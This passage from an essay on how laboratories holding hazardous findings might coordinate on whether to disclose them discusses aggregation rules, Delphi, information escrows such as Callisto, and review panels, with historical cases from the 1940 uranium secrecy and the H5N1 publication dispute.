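Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) call such failures rare, in the mathematical sense that almost any small change to the probabilities removes them. The LessWrong review illustrates this with two people who each roll a die and want to know whether they rolled the same number. With fair dice, each puts the chance of a match at one in six whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing from each other's estimates. If the dice are slightly uneven, with chances running from 16.4% for one face to 17.0% for another, someone who says exactly 17.0% reveals their roll.

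Sharing an exact number doesn't help people who need to keep a secret, because it solves the problem only by revealing their evidence. Rounding to the nearest 5% would hide the roll, but then everyone would say 15% and again learn nothing. In practice, few people could decode a figure this way, because they would need to know every piece of evidence the other person might have and what figure each would lead to. The reviewer expects that a human trying it would often get stuck.

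The holders may be able to compromise by revealing a little evidence, chosen for its bearing on the decision. In the two-bit case, a single bit is enough. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem. Alice and Bob each make a private observation and send messages to Charlie, who knows nothing else and chooses an action that affects them all equally. Charlie is in much the same position as an intermediary.

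They describe cases in which Alice and Bob agree at once on the best action but do very badly. If the best decision needs at least C bits of communication, the agreed action may score only 2^(−C/2) out of a maximum of 1, which is about 0.03 for C = 10. Waiting until the agreed action will never change again guarantees at least this much, but the number of steps can be proportional to the number of possible observations, even though Alice could identify hers among a thousand in ten bits.

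More hopefully, they show that if some short exchange leads to a good decision, a computer can efficiently design a fairly short one that does nearly as well. The computer needs a full description of the possible observations, their probabilities and the value of every action in each case. For hazardous findings, somebody would have to write down the dangerous possibilities in advance, and the messages would still reveal part of what each laboratory knows.

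### Anonymous rounds

*Rational Dialogs* notes that people have used structured dialogues extensively to pool what experts know. The best-known method is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND, an American research organisation, in the early 1950s. Experts answer a question separately. A coordinator sends back a summary, such as the median and the range, sometimes with anonymous reasons. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

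One of its first uses concerned a military secret. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones, after some corrections by the organisers, from 167 to 360. The answers converged, but there was no true figure to check them against. RAND published an account only about ten years later.

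Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi was more accurate than combining participants' separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about the same in two. It also beat ordinary group discussion in five studies out of eight and did worse in one. However, many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, not specialists judging a new hazard. Fred Woudenberg, who reviewed the method in 1991, was more sceptical and attributed much of the convergence to pressure to conform.

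If our five laboratories used Delphi, D would learn that the median was −1.4 and that its own estimate was the highest, but not who had given the others. It could then check its estimate for mistakes. But if D was right because it knew about a new vaccine, it might abandon the best evidence in the group after seeing a summary containing only numbers. An anonymous note about the vaccine would help the others and reveal much less than the finding itself. However, an outsider who saw the note might learn which disease the finding concerned, and perhaps which laboratory had written the note. Delphi with reasons can therefore be more accurate, but the coordinator has to decide which reasons are safe to pass on.

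### Exaggeration and guesswork

The laboratories have so far reported honestly, but one that feels strongly may report a more extreme number than it believes, especially if nobody can ask for its reasons. The five original estimates have a mean of −1.0 and a median of −1.4, so the finding is withheld under either measure. If D reports +10 instead of +0.3, the median stays at −1.4, but the mean rises to +0.94 and the finding would be released if the decision used the mean.

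If the estimates are combined by taking the median, D cannot gain by exaggerating. D's estimate is already above the middle, so reporting a higher number would not change the result, and reporting a lower one could only move the result away from what D wants. The same is true in reverse for a laboratory below the middle. The median is positive only if at least three of the five laboratories report positive numbers.

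A limited scale would also help. If estimates had to lie between −3 and +3, D could raise the mean only to −0.46. But everyone would then have a reason to choose one end of the scale, and if they all did, the average would become a majority vote. Another option is to drop the highest and lowest estimates and average the rest, so that D's +10 would have no effect. With honest, independent estimates, this method wrongly releases a finding with V* = −1 about 1.8% of the time, a rate between those of the average and the median.

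But these methods also suppress honest alarms. Suppose three laboratories estimate +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, a fourth says −0.4, and C has discovered an easy route to mass murder and says −50. The median is +0.1, so the group publishes. The mean is about −10, so using it would have stopped publication. An intermediary who isn't given reasons cannot tell C's genuine warning from an exaggeration like D's. The median seems the safer choice when the main worry is dishonesty, since it loses little accuracy when errors are correlated. But it is a poor choice if one laboratory is likely to know something terrible that the others do not.

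Laboratories may also report numbers without having done much work. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine 11 agents who want to know which of two answers has the majority. Learning its own information lowers an agent's utility by 0.4, and a correct result raises it by 1. An agent's answer matters only if the other ten split evenly, which happens about a quarter of the time. If the others all do the work, an agent that does it too gets 0.6, while one that guesses can expect about 0.875. So each is tempted to guess, and if they all do, the result is no better than chance.

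With five agents, each one's answer decides the result 37.5% of the time, and an agent still does better by guessing. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz suggest asking the agents one at a time and telling each what the earlier ones answered. If the first four split two against two, the fifth knows that its answer will decide the result and has a good reason to investigate. With hazardous findings, the drawback is that the laboratories would see one another's opinions, which some may have wanted to keep private.

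### Rewarding honest estimates

Forecasters have another way to encourage honesty and effort, which is to score each forecast once the answer is known. Suppose a laboratory reports a probability r that some event will happen. Under a common scoring rule, its penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. If the laboratory really believes the probability is p, it expects a penalty of

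p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The expected penalty is smallest when r = p. A laboratory that believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.57 if it reports 90%. A scoring rule is proper if the honest answer has the best expected score.

This works well for rain or elections, but the effect of publishing a hazardous finding may never become clear. If the group withholds it, nobody learns what publication would have done. If the group publishes and no attack follows, the finding may have been harmless, or an attack may still come in 20 years. The scores would also be lopsided, because a disaster can prove an optimist wrong, but nothing can prove a pessimist wrong if the group takes their advice and withholds the finding.

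An intermediary could instead ask related questions whose answers will become known. For example, the laboratories could estimate the chance that somebody else will publish the same finding within two years if they withhold it. This matters for the decision because secrecy achieves little if the finding is about to come out anyway. If the group does withhold the finding, it can later check the estimates. The intermediary could also include test questions from the same field whose answers it already knows, and give more weight to laboratories that do well on them. Neither approach directly shows whether a laboratory is good at judging catastrophic risks.

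Other methods score people against one another when no one will ever learn the correct answer. In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. People score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose all five laboratories predict that 10% will favour publication, but only D does. The actual share is 20%, twice the prediction, so D gains from its answer despite being in the minority.

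This is attractive because it doesn't simply reward conformity. But Prelec's original proof assumes a common prior, like Aumann's, and many respondents, while a hazardous finding may have only a handful of holders. Respondents must also care about the reward. If D believes that publication would save thousands of lives, it has little reason to give up +10 for a better score.

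## Finding out who else holds the secret

Votes and averages require knowing who the participants are. The five laboratories have known this so far, but real holders of a secret may know much less. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues remark that people in this situation may not even know that the others exist.

The number of peers matters to D even if it never speaks to them. The more laboratories could publish, the more cautious each should be, and Bostrom and colleagues note that working out the right amount of caution typically requires knowing or estimating how many there are. A wrong estimate in either direction leads to worse decisions. If D believes it is one of four and sets its threshold at 1, but is actually alone, it will withhold a useful finding (V* = +1) half the time instead of 15.9% of the time. If four laboratories each believe they are alone, none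 of them allows for the others, and the unilateralist's curse is not reduced at all.

### Guessing the number of peers

Rotblat could not ask strangers about the bomb. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and Bostrom and colleagues say he was right. He had good grounds for his guess, because fission was public knowledge by then and many laboratories could study it.

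D can reason in much the same way. Suppose 200 other laboratories have the tools to make the same finding as D, but D cannot tell whether the finding was easy or hard. If it was easy, each laboratory had a 2% chance of making it, and about four will have done so. If it was hard, each had a 0.2% chance, and most likely none has. Before doing the work, D would have thought these possibilities equally likely.

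D's own success is evidence that the finding was easy. D was ten times as likely to make the finding if it was easy, so, starting from even odds, D should now put the chance that it was easy at 10/11, or 91%. A team proud of its discovery may be slow to draw this conclusion.

D then searches the literature and finds nothing. How much D can infer from this depends on how likely the other laboratories would be to publish the finding if they had it. If 84.1% of holders would publish, as in the earlier model of a useful finding, the lack of a paper would be surprising unless the finding was hard. The chance that it was easy drops to 32%, and there is about an 80% chance that D is alone. But if the finding is harmful and only 15.9% of holders would publish, the chance that it was easy drops only to 85%, and D should expect about three other laboratories to be withholding the same finding.

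The absence of publications is therefore hardest to interpret when the finding looks dangerous. D may be the only one to have found it, with nobody to defer to, or several laboratories may have found it and all decided to keep quiet, in which case D should take their judgement seriously. These figures also rest on D's guesses of 2% and 0.2%, which it has no good way to check.

### Asking around

Suppose Einstein had foreseen the atomic bomb as soon as he realised that E = mc², and had kept his work secret. As physics advanced, others would have had the same insight, and some of them might have kept quiet too. How could these people have found one another without going public?

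A pessimist would say that people can't find out who else holds a secret without giving some of it away, because any change in a person's behaviour is at least slight evidence of what that person believes. Even a vague question to pox researchers would show them roughly where to look. Similarly, publicly calling for an agreement not to build an AI with a certain property tells everyone that the property might be worth building.

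Still, some questions reveal much less than others. A biosecurity adviser who hears from many worried scientists will learn little from one more request for a conversation if the first message leaves out the details. A letter to a competitor reveals more, because the competitor knows what the sender works on and can make a good guess at the secret.

Whether people with a very dangerous idea should look for one another depends on how soon others are likely to find it. If D is almost certainly alone and nobody else is likely to make the finding for decades, it makes sense for D to destroy its notes and say nothing, as the pessimist might advise. But D's silence doesn't stop another laboratory from publishing. If others will rediscover the idea within a few years anyway, D may do more good by warning people it trusts before less trustworthy people find it.

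Holders could also use a meeting place that they would all think of without discussing it. This might be a website for people with worrying ideas, perhaps with messages that only someone who had the same idea could read. The meeting place would have to be famous before anyone needed it, because holders could not easily ask others where to find it.

### Whose judgement should count

Even if D could find everybody, it would still have to decide which of them were its peers. The simplest answer is to count everyone who could disclose the finding. Bostrom and colleagues consider this practical because such a group is often relatively easy to identify. That is true of countries that could carry out a geoengineering project, but much less so of laboratories with a secret.

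They also consider including everyone competent to judge, whether or not they could act. An immunologist might understand D's finding without being able to reproduce it. On moral grounds, the vote could include everyone the decision would affect. In their example, three agents could carry out a project and two favour it, but it would affect millions of other people, nearly all of whom think it would do more harm than good. It may seem wrong for the two to overrule them.

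The millions can't vote on a hazardous finding unless somebody tells them what it is. A government or health agency would have to represent them, and it would then hold the secret too. Adding people who saw where the research was heading and stopped is more manageable, because they already know part of the secret. But they are especially hard to find because they have no results to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons to exclude anyone who intends to ignore the result. It seems unfair to let someone influence what the others do without making the same sacrifice, and the prospect of losing a vote may encourage people to comply. But excluding D would not stop it from publishing, and the others would lose whatever D knows. An intermediary could avoid some of this loss by using D's estimate as evidence while giving votes only to laboratories that promise to abide by the result.

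D may therefore need two counts. The first is the number of laboratories that are able to publish and might do so, which determines how cautious D should be. The second is the number of people whose opinions could improve the decision, which may be much larger.

### Deposits that wait for a match

Victims of sexual harassment face a similar difficulty. A student may be willing to support somebody else's complaint against a professor but not to make the first one, since she doesn't know whether there are other victims or whether they would come forward. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose that she give her complaint to a trusted agent. The agent keeps it sealed until a set number of people have accused the same professor, then sends all the complaints to the authorities together. If she gets tired of waiting, she can still complain directly.

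The agent does not tell her whether anyone has already made a deposit. This protects earlier depositors and makes the complaints more credible, because nobody can copy an accusation they haven't seen. Similarly, if B and C separately deposited the same finding, their match would show that two groups could make it independently. This would be useful to know, since a finding two groups have already made may not stay secret for long.

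The main drawback is that some deposits never find a match. Ayres and Unkovic simulate professors who harass between one and four students, using figures based on informal guesses by professors and students. Without an escrow, 10% of victims make a first complaint. With one, 5% of those victims use the escrow instead, as do 15% of those who would otherwise have stayed silent. If two deposits are enough to open the escrow, the average chance that a harasser is investigated rises from 27.3% to 31.2%. For a professor with only one victim, the chance falls from 10% to 9.5%, because that victim's deposit can never be matched. On average, a deposit has a 74% chance of never finding a match.

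In this simulation, 14% of all victims use the escrow. The table shows the chance that D's deposit would find enough matches if D and its four peers had a similar service. The chance depends on how likely each peer is to use the service and how many deposits are needed in total, including D's.

| Chance that each peer uses it | Two deposits needed | Three needed | Five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 45.3% | 9.7% | 0.04% |
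| 50% | 93.8% | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 97.3% | 41.0% |

If few laboratories use the service, D learns little from finding no match. At the 14% rate, its deposit would find no match more than half the time, even though four other laboratories held the same finding.

Ayres and Unkovic describe other escrows that had already been tried. In a 2004 escrow at Yale University, 773 people secretly entered a total of 5,143 names of people they were attracted to, and the system found 856 mutual matches. Nebraska offered people in legal disputes over money an escrow that would reveal the two sides' settlement offers only if they overlapped. People deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled this way. The Yale students had a better chance of matching because many of them took part at once and each could enter several names.

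Adoption agencies and state governments must also choose whether to wait for matches or look for them. About 30 US states keep a register that puts an adopted person in touch with a birth parent if both agree. Some states also let a confidential intermediary contact the parent on the adopted person's behalf. An intermediary that approached laboratories on D's behalf would probably find more peers than one that waited, but it would also alert some laboratories that had never made the finding.

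### Callisto's matching system

When Ayres and Unkovic wrote their article, nobody had yet put an allegation escrow into practice. Callisto, an American non-profit, now runs a similar system for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor enters the state where the incident happened, her contact details and something that uniquely identifies the offender, such as a phone number, an email address or a social media account. Callisto encrypts the entry so that at first only she can read it.

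If someone else enters the same identifier, Callisto notifies each survivor separately and offers her a meeting with a confidential adviser. Anjana Rajan, who presented the system for Callisto, said this adviser is a lawyer and the only person at Callisto who can decrypt the entries, and only after a match. The lawyer speaks to each survivor separately before connecting them.

In Ayres and Unkovic's design, a match automatically starts a formal complaint. Callisto sends nothing to the authorities and lets survivors decide what to do next. Callisto's approach would suit laboratories better, because two holders who have just found each other will usually want to talk before either commits to anything.

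According to Callisto's *Our Impact*, the system has been open to every US college since autumn 2023, and survivors in 49 states have created accounts. Some matches have involved three or more survivors, and others have connected people on opposite coasts. One survivor wrote for Callisto that she expected nothing to come of her entry but had a match within months. She later learned that the same person had harmed several other students, each of whom had wanted to report it but felt unable to do so alone. These matches show that an escrow can bring together people who didn't know about each other, although the accounts are Callisto's own and we can't tell from successful matches how many people are still waiting for one.

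Users have to trust Callisto's software and its lawyers. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) proposes dividing this trust among several organisations with independent interests. The organisations match allegations jointly, and no minority of them can open an allegation early, even with the help of other accusers. The paper tests a prototype and finds the approach feasible. A majority of the organisations could still collude, so the choice of organisations matters.

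### Signing only if enough others sign

People matched by Callisto learn that they are not alone, but they still have to decide whether to speak out. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, analyses an arrangement in which people make that decision in advance. In his example, university staff privately sign a letter about a controversial subject. An administrator publishes their names together once 200 people have signed, and destroys the list if too few do.

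In the model, a signer benefits from speaking out but risks retaliation, which is worse when the group is small. In one of Cashman's examples, the harm from exposure is 1 − y, where y is the share of possible supporters whose names appear. One-fifth of possible supporters, the "vanguard", will take part whatever the others do. The letter appears when 70% have signed, and the effort of signing counts as a loss of 0.06 whether or not the letter appears.

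Someone who speaks openly could end up in a group of any size from 20% to 100%. If these sizes are all equally likely, the harm from exposure averages 0.40, so speaking is worthwhile only for people who value it at more than 0.40. A person who signs the conditional letter is named only if the group reaches 70%, and in that range the harm averages 0.15. Signing also takes effort, counted as 0.06, even when the group falls short. The group reaches 70% three-eighths of the time, so the benefit on those occasions must also make up for 0.06 ÷ 0.375, or 0.16, bringing the total to 0.31. People who value speaking out at between 0.31 and 0.40 would therefore sign the letter but not speak openly.

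Cashman supposes that people have slightly different information about how much support there is, and shows that someone who is evenly undecided will reason as if all sizes were equally likely. The argument also depends on a vanguard large enough to reach the threshold by itself when conditions are good. Without one, nobody has a reason to make the effort first.

His rule is to set the threshold at the smallest number of signers who would be safe together, then publish at that number or any larger one. A lower threshold would expose people to retaliation, while a higher one would suppress some letters that were safe to publish. If the administrator published a letter with 200 names but not one with 250, new supporters could prevent publication by signing.

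A more serious danger is that the contract is fake and the administrator is collecting names for the other side. In the example, a signer whose name leaked would have only the vanguard for protection, and her loss from exposure would be 0.8. By Cashman's formula, signing loses its advantage over speaking openly if she thinks the chance of a trap is above 3.8%.

Infiltrators may also sign a genuine letter and disown it as soon as it appears, leaving the sincere signers in a smaller group than they agreed to. Suppose that 100 lasting signatures would make everyone safe, that 20 people are certain not to recant, and that up to a fifth of the others might. The threshold should then be 20 + 80/0.8, or 120. The administrator can check that signers are eligible and sign only once, but as Cashman points out, these checks can't reveal why they signed.

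### From accusations to ideas

An escrow for hazardous ideas could reuse many features of these systems. Depositors would not need to know who else held the same idea, or whether anyone did, and they would learn nothing about one another until there was a match. Several organisations could share custody so that none could open a deposit alone.

Laboratories, however, have little reason to set a high threshold. Whistle-blowers are harder to retaliate against when more of them come forward, but each laboratory that joins a discussion of D's finding is another possible source of a leak. If each of five laboratories had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 22.6%. Cashman says that his model does not fit cases where a single report is enough, and a single publication is enough to release a secret. A threshold of two would usually be best for laboratories,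 since a higher one would mainly make them less likely to find anyone.

Matching is also much harder. Two survivors who know the same offender can type the same phone number, but two laboratories will rarely describe a finding in the same words, so someone or something has to recognise that their descriptions mean the same thing. A phone number is also harmless in itself, whereas a usable description of D's finding might contain what D wants to keep secret. If the descriptions are vague enough to be safe, the escrow may match laboratories whose findings are quite different.

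The infiltrators would behave differently too. A spy could deposit a guess, such as a particular gene added to a particular virus, and if it matched, the spy would learn that the guess was right and that a real laboratory took it seriously. To slow down guessing, the escrow could admit only verified researchers and limit how many ideas each could deposit. It could also have a person speak to both sides before connecting them, as Callisto does. But a dishonest researcher at a respected laboratory might pass these checks.

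Cashman distinguishes between keeping names secret when too few people sign and hiding the fact that anyone tried. A failed letter about university policy may embarrass its organisers, even if nobody learns who signed it. For hazardous findings, a visible attempt could be the main source of harm, because an escrow set up for pox viruses, or one that displayed a count of deposits by subject, would show outsiders where to look. A single permanent service for hazards of every kind, with no public count, would be safer.

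Laboratories may not always need names either. Cashman describes a "credible poll", in which an administrator checks who has signed but publishes only the number. If D only wants to know how cautious to be, it would be enough to tell D privately that three other laboratories have deposited the same finding. The laboratories could not identify one another, but the message would still confirm to anyone who had guessed the idea correctly that it was real. The count would also be only a minimum, because some holders would never use the service.

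Conditional signatures could be more useful for issuing a joint warning. Scientists who think a line of research is too dangerous may worry about offending colleagues or funders if they say so alone. A letter published only once enough people had signed would protect them in the way Cashman describes, provided its wording did not reveal the hazard.

### Widening the circle by hand

The scientists who assessed mirror bacteria relied on personal contact instead of an escrow. By the time they published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, the group had 38 authors from many fields. Immunologists could judge whether the body would be able to fight such bacteria, and ecologists could judge what might keep them in check outdoors. Some of the authors had hoped to create mirror cells.

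This last group was probably the most important to include, since its members were among the few people who might have created the hazard. They were also easy to find, because they had discussed their ambitions publicly. Publication then opened the discussion to everyone else, including anyone who had privately worried about the same thing. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025.

This approach works best when the research programme is public and only the danger is new. It would not suit D, whose finding is itself the secret.

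## Reviewers and custodians who read the secret

D could ask an outsider it trusts to read and judge its finding. This adds one more reader, but it avoids several problems that make votes, averages and matching systems fail. An expert can recognise two descriptions of the same finding even if they share few words. In the two-bit example, somebody who reads both researchers' files will see whether the bits match. An expert can also ask C why it put the value of publishing at −1.9, and find out whether C knows something terrible or is just nervous.

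An intermediary of this kind can do two jobs. A reviewer reads the finding and advises whether to publish it, while a custodian keeps whatever the authors leave out and decides who may see it later. A review may take weeks, but a custodian may have to look after a file for decades. Many past arrangements had reviewers but no custodian, which usually left the authors in control of access to what they had withheld.

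### From submission to release

Suppose D submits its finding to a small independent panel. D first sends a summary that names the field and the general kind of harm but leaves out the method. The panel uses the summary to choose readers, and only they receive the full paper. The panel also records the date, so D can prove it was first if another laboratory publishes.

The panel should check for conflicts of interest before anyone opens the paper. The people who understand a finding best are often the author's friends or rivals, and a rival might gain from delaying the paper or seeing it early. The chair of PLOS One's panel on the horsepox paper, for example, knew Evans well. A panel can't exclude everyone in the field, but it can put the technical questions to specialists and let outsiders weigh their answers.

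The readers then assess how much the paper would help someone who wanted to do harm. Lewis and colleagues suggest comparing it with what is already widely available. If an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, they treat the piece that is hardest to discover as the most hazardous, and that piece may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. They also consider the likely attackers. A few sophisticated groups could probably work out an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it would help them little. But if the danger comes from many unskilled people, most of them might not have managed even an easy step without the paper.

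Besides answering yes or no, the panel may ask D to remove a passage, to wait until a defence is ready, or to publish the conclusions and share the details only with approved researchers. If D removes anything, someone has to store it, and the panel should decide at the start when it will reconsider releasing it. Otherwise the details may stay secret long after they have stopped being dangerous, because nobody has the job of releasing them.

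Each extra reader may catch a mistake but may also leak the finding. Consider again a harmful finding with V* = −1. Suppose that the panel averages its members' estimates, that their errors have a standard deviation of 1, and that any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If each reader also has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chances are as follows:

| Readers | Panel wrongly approves | Somebody leaks | Finding comes out either way |
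|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 5.9% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 18.3% | 25.5% |

Two readers do best on these assumptions, and ten do much worse than one. If each reader had only a 0.5% chance of leaking, the best number would be about five. The 2% chance used here is invented, and a real panel would struggle to estimate its own, but the table shows that adding specialists who think alike can do more harm than good.

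### The uranium papers

Physicists tried to restrict the publication of uranium research twice, first by asking everyone to agree and then by setting up a committee.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, made the first attempt. He wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to share their results on nuclear fission privately instead of publishing them. Weart reconstructs the episode from letters, telegrams and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was the only one doing the same experiment as the physicists at Columbia University. Szilard said he might send a cable later if his colleagues agreed on any restrictions. No cable came, so Joliot's team assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which might cause more fission.

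The Columbia physicists had reached the same result. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal Physical Review to hold back their papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive copies in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

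Joliot refused in early April. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth attributes the refusal to a letter that an American group had sent to Physical Review before everyone had joined the agreement. In their telegram, the French complained about an American news report of the Washington group's work, which is probably what Smyth had in mind. If so, the refusal rested partly on a mistake, because the Washington group had seen neutrons from a side effect of fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction, and had not reached the French result first.

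Weart gives other reasons that may have mattered more. Joliot believed in open science, and his team feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. They also doubted that so many laboratories would keep to an unprecedented agreement with so little backing. As far as they knew, its only promoters were two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. An intermediary's reputation can therefore decide whether such a scheme starts.

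Columbia gave up and let its papers be published. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The estimate led a British physicist to warn his government, and German scientists wrote to two government departments in their country.

By 1940, with Europe at war, physicists in America had already withheld a few papers. Szilard withheld one of his own in February. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon would be suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that, without his realising it, pointed to the easiest route to a bomb. The government offered no help. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee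 that April suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee at the National Research Council to control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April and Weart to about the beginning of June. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, the committee began in the spring and became formal in June, so Breit probably proposed it in April and had it working by early summer. The main committee, under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart, covered every field of military interest, and Breit ran a subcommittee on uranium.

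When an editor had doubts about a uranium paper, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other five members of his subcommittee, collected their opinions and told the editor the result. The members let some papers through as harmless. The others were to be circulated to a limited number of researchers and eventually published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of each author's public spirit. This answered one of Joliot's worries, since an author who waited would not lose credit for being first.

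Breit chose readers he personally trusted. In *Gregory Breit* (1975), an American Institute of Physics interview, he recalled that they took part without official clearance, and that he left out Szilard because some people were prejudiced against him. Someone in a senior position also feared that the physicist Hans Bethe was unreliable. Breit partly hid the subject by naming the subcommittee after isotopes instead of uranium. Several readers had a stake in the papers because they worked on fission themselves and got an early look at competitors' results, but almost nobody else could have judged the work.

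Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the wider committee, according to the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and praises the scientists' complete cooperation. He was writing for the government that had benefited, and he gives no count of the papers the committee stopped. He also says the flow of papers soon dried up because most physicists had joined the war effort, so the committee was most useful for only a short time.

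The best evidence that secrecy made a difference concerns the carbon measurement. German scientists made a similar measurement, got the wrong answer and spent the war trying to obtain enough of a much rarer material. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Pegram persuaded Fermi to withhold the figure before Breit's system was running. The committee made such decisions routine, so they no longer depended on Szilard hearing about each paper in time.

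A hazard that nobody had noticed could still get into print. The 15 June 1940 issue of Physical Review included a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that described the first step of the process in Turner's secret paper. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped win support for Breit's plan. After Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium, it submitted its letters to the same journal in the usual way, but their details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference.

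Releasing the papers was harder than Breit had promised because the army had taken over the secret. According to APS News (2024), seven leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, signed a statement in February 1946 recommending the release of wartime research where this would not endanger national security. That August, a new law placed nearly all information about atomic energy under government control from the moment anyone produced it. Quist explains that this applied even to private research. The physicists had agreed to a temporary delay run by their colleagues, but within six years those colleagues no longer controlled the delay or when it would end.

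### The H5N1 papers

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity because recent papers that worried security experts had fallen outside the areas that classification and export controls usually covered (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The board was to help judge whether proposed research posed a threat, but in 2011 it had to deal with two experiments that were already complete, one by Fouchier in the Netherlands and one by Kawaoka in the United States.

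In its first recommendation, in December 2011, the board advised the journals to print the papers' general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Accounts of this advice differ but are compatible. Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publishing the papers, which is true of the versions submitted. According to a note in the National Academies' workshop publication *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the board recommended removing details of the methods. Michael Imperiale, one of the board's first members, told the workshop that it wanted to withhold information about the mutations.

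The US government said it would arrange secure access to the missing details for people with a legitimate need, such as health officials watching for dangerous strains in birds. This required a custodian who could check applicants from many countries and answer them quickly in an outbreak. Nobody had set one up by the time the board reviewed the papers again.

*Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (Imperiale and Relman, 2017) describes one of the obstacles. Since 1985, a presidential directive had required American officials either to classify fundamental research or to allow its unrestricted publication. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel had suggested that a few "gray areas" might need something in between. It meant research that was close to a military use, would give an adversary a short-term advantage and was not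 already in that adversary's hands. Among other things, the panel suggested that researchers could voluntarily limit distribution, much as the physicists had in 1940.

Imperiale and Relman consider classification unsuitable for work that comes out of open, international research. It would have been especially hard to apply to Fouchier's experiment, which took place in another country. The Dutch government tried to use its export controls instead. Lewis and colleagues say critics have called this approach inappropriate for biology.

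In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay, because of the research's value to public health. At the end of March the American board examined revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's, and by 12 votes to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in Nature in May and Fouchier's in Science in June.

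The board's official explanation was that it had new information. The revised papers were clearer, and Fouchier's made plain that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. The board concluded that the papers would not immediately help anyone endanger the public, and it considered it important for countries to share flu research freely. One member who disagreed, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to officials that they had arranged the meeting's speakers and agenda to produce this result.

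The new information probably changed some members' minds, especially about Kawaoka's paper, on which they all agreed. But it can't fully explain the shift, since six members read the same revised paper by Fouchier and still objected. The lack of a custodian must also have made redaction less attractive. In December the board could expect health agencies to receive whatever the journals left out. By March, redaction might have kept the details from the people who most needed them, so a member who had wanted limited sharing might reasonably have preferred full publication.

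Imperiale told the workshop that the journals, the authors and the US National Institutes of Health did not heed the board's first recommendation. That is true of the outcome, because no redacted version ever appeared. However, the journals held the papers for several months while the arguments went on, and by the time the journals printed them, most of the board supported publication. The delay gave the board time to obtain better information but did not produce the restricted access that the first recommendation needed.

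### The toxin nobody else could test

The botulinum team in California withheld the details of its work. It had consulted government agencies, which gave it a form of review, but it remained the custodian of its own secret.

According to Lewis and colleagues, the journal agreed to leave out the sequence because nobody yet had an antitoxin against the new toxin. The secrecy itself made that claim hard to check, a problem that an independent custodian could have avoided. The CDC's mouse experiments later undermined the claim and removed much of the case for withholding the sequence.

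In a commentary on the new tests, Paul Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, argued that scientists have a duty to let others work on countermeasures and that obstructing competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons is unethical. The passage that Lewis and colleagues quote states a general principle and gives no evidence that the team had such motives. But researchers who control access to their own finding will always be open to this suspicion, because they gain from being the only people who can study it.

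An outside custodian could have arranged for two or three qualified laboratories to test the strain confidentially before the papers appeared. If the tests had shown that the antitoxin protected animals, the journal might have had no reason to omit the sequence. Lewis and colleagues think the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. They expected the toxin to become, at worst, a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and even that would have required considerable skill.

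### Screening by journals

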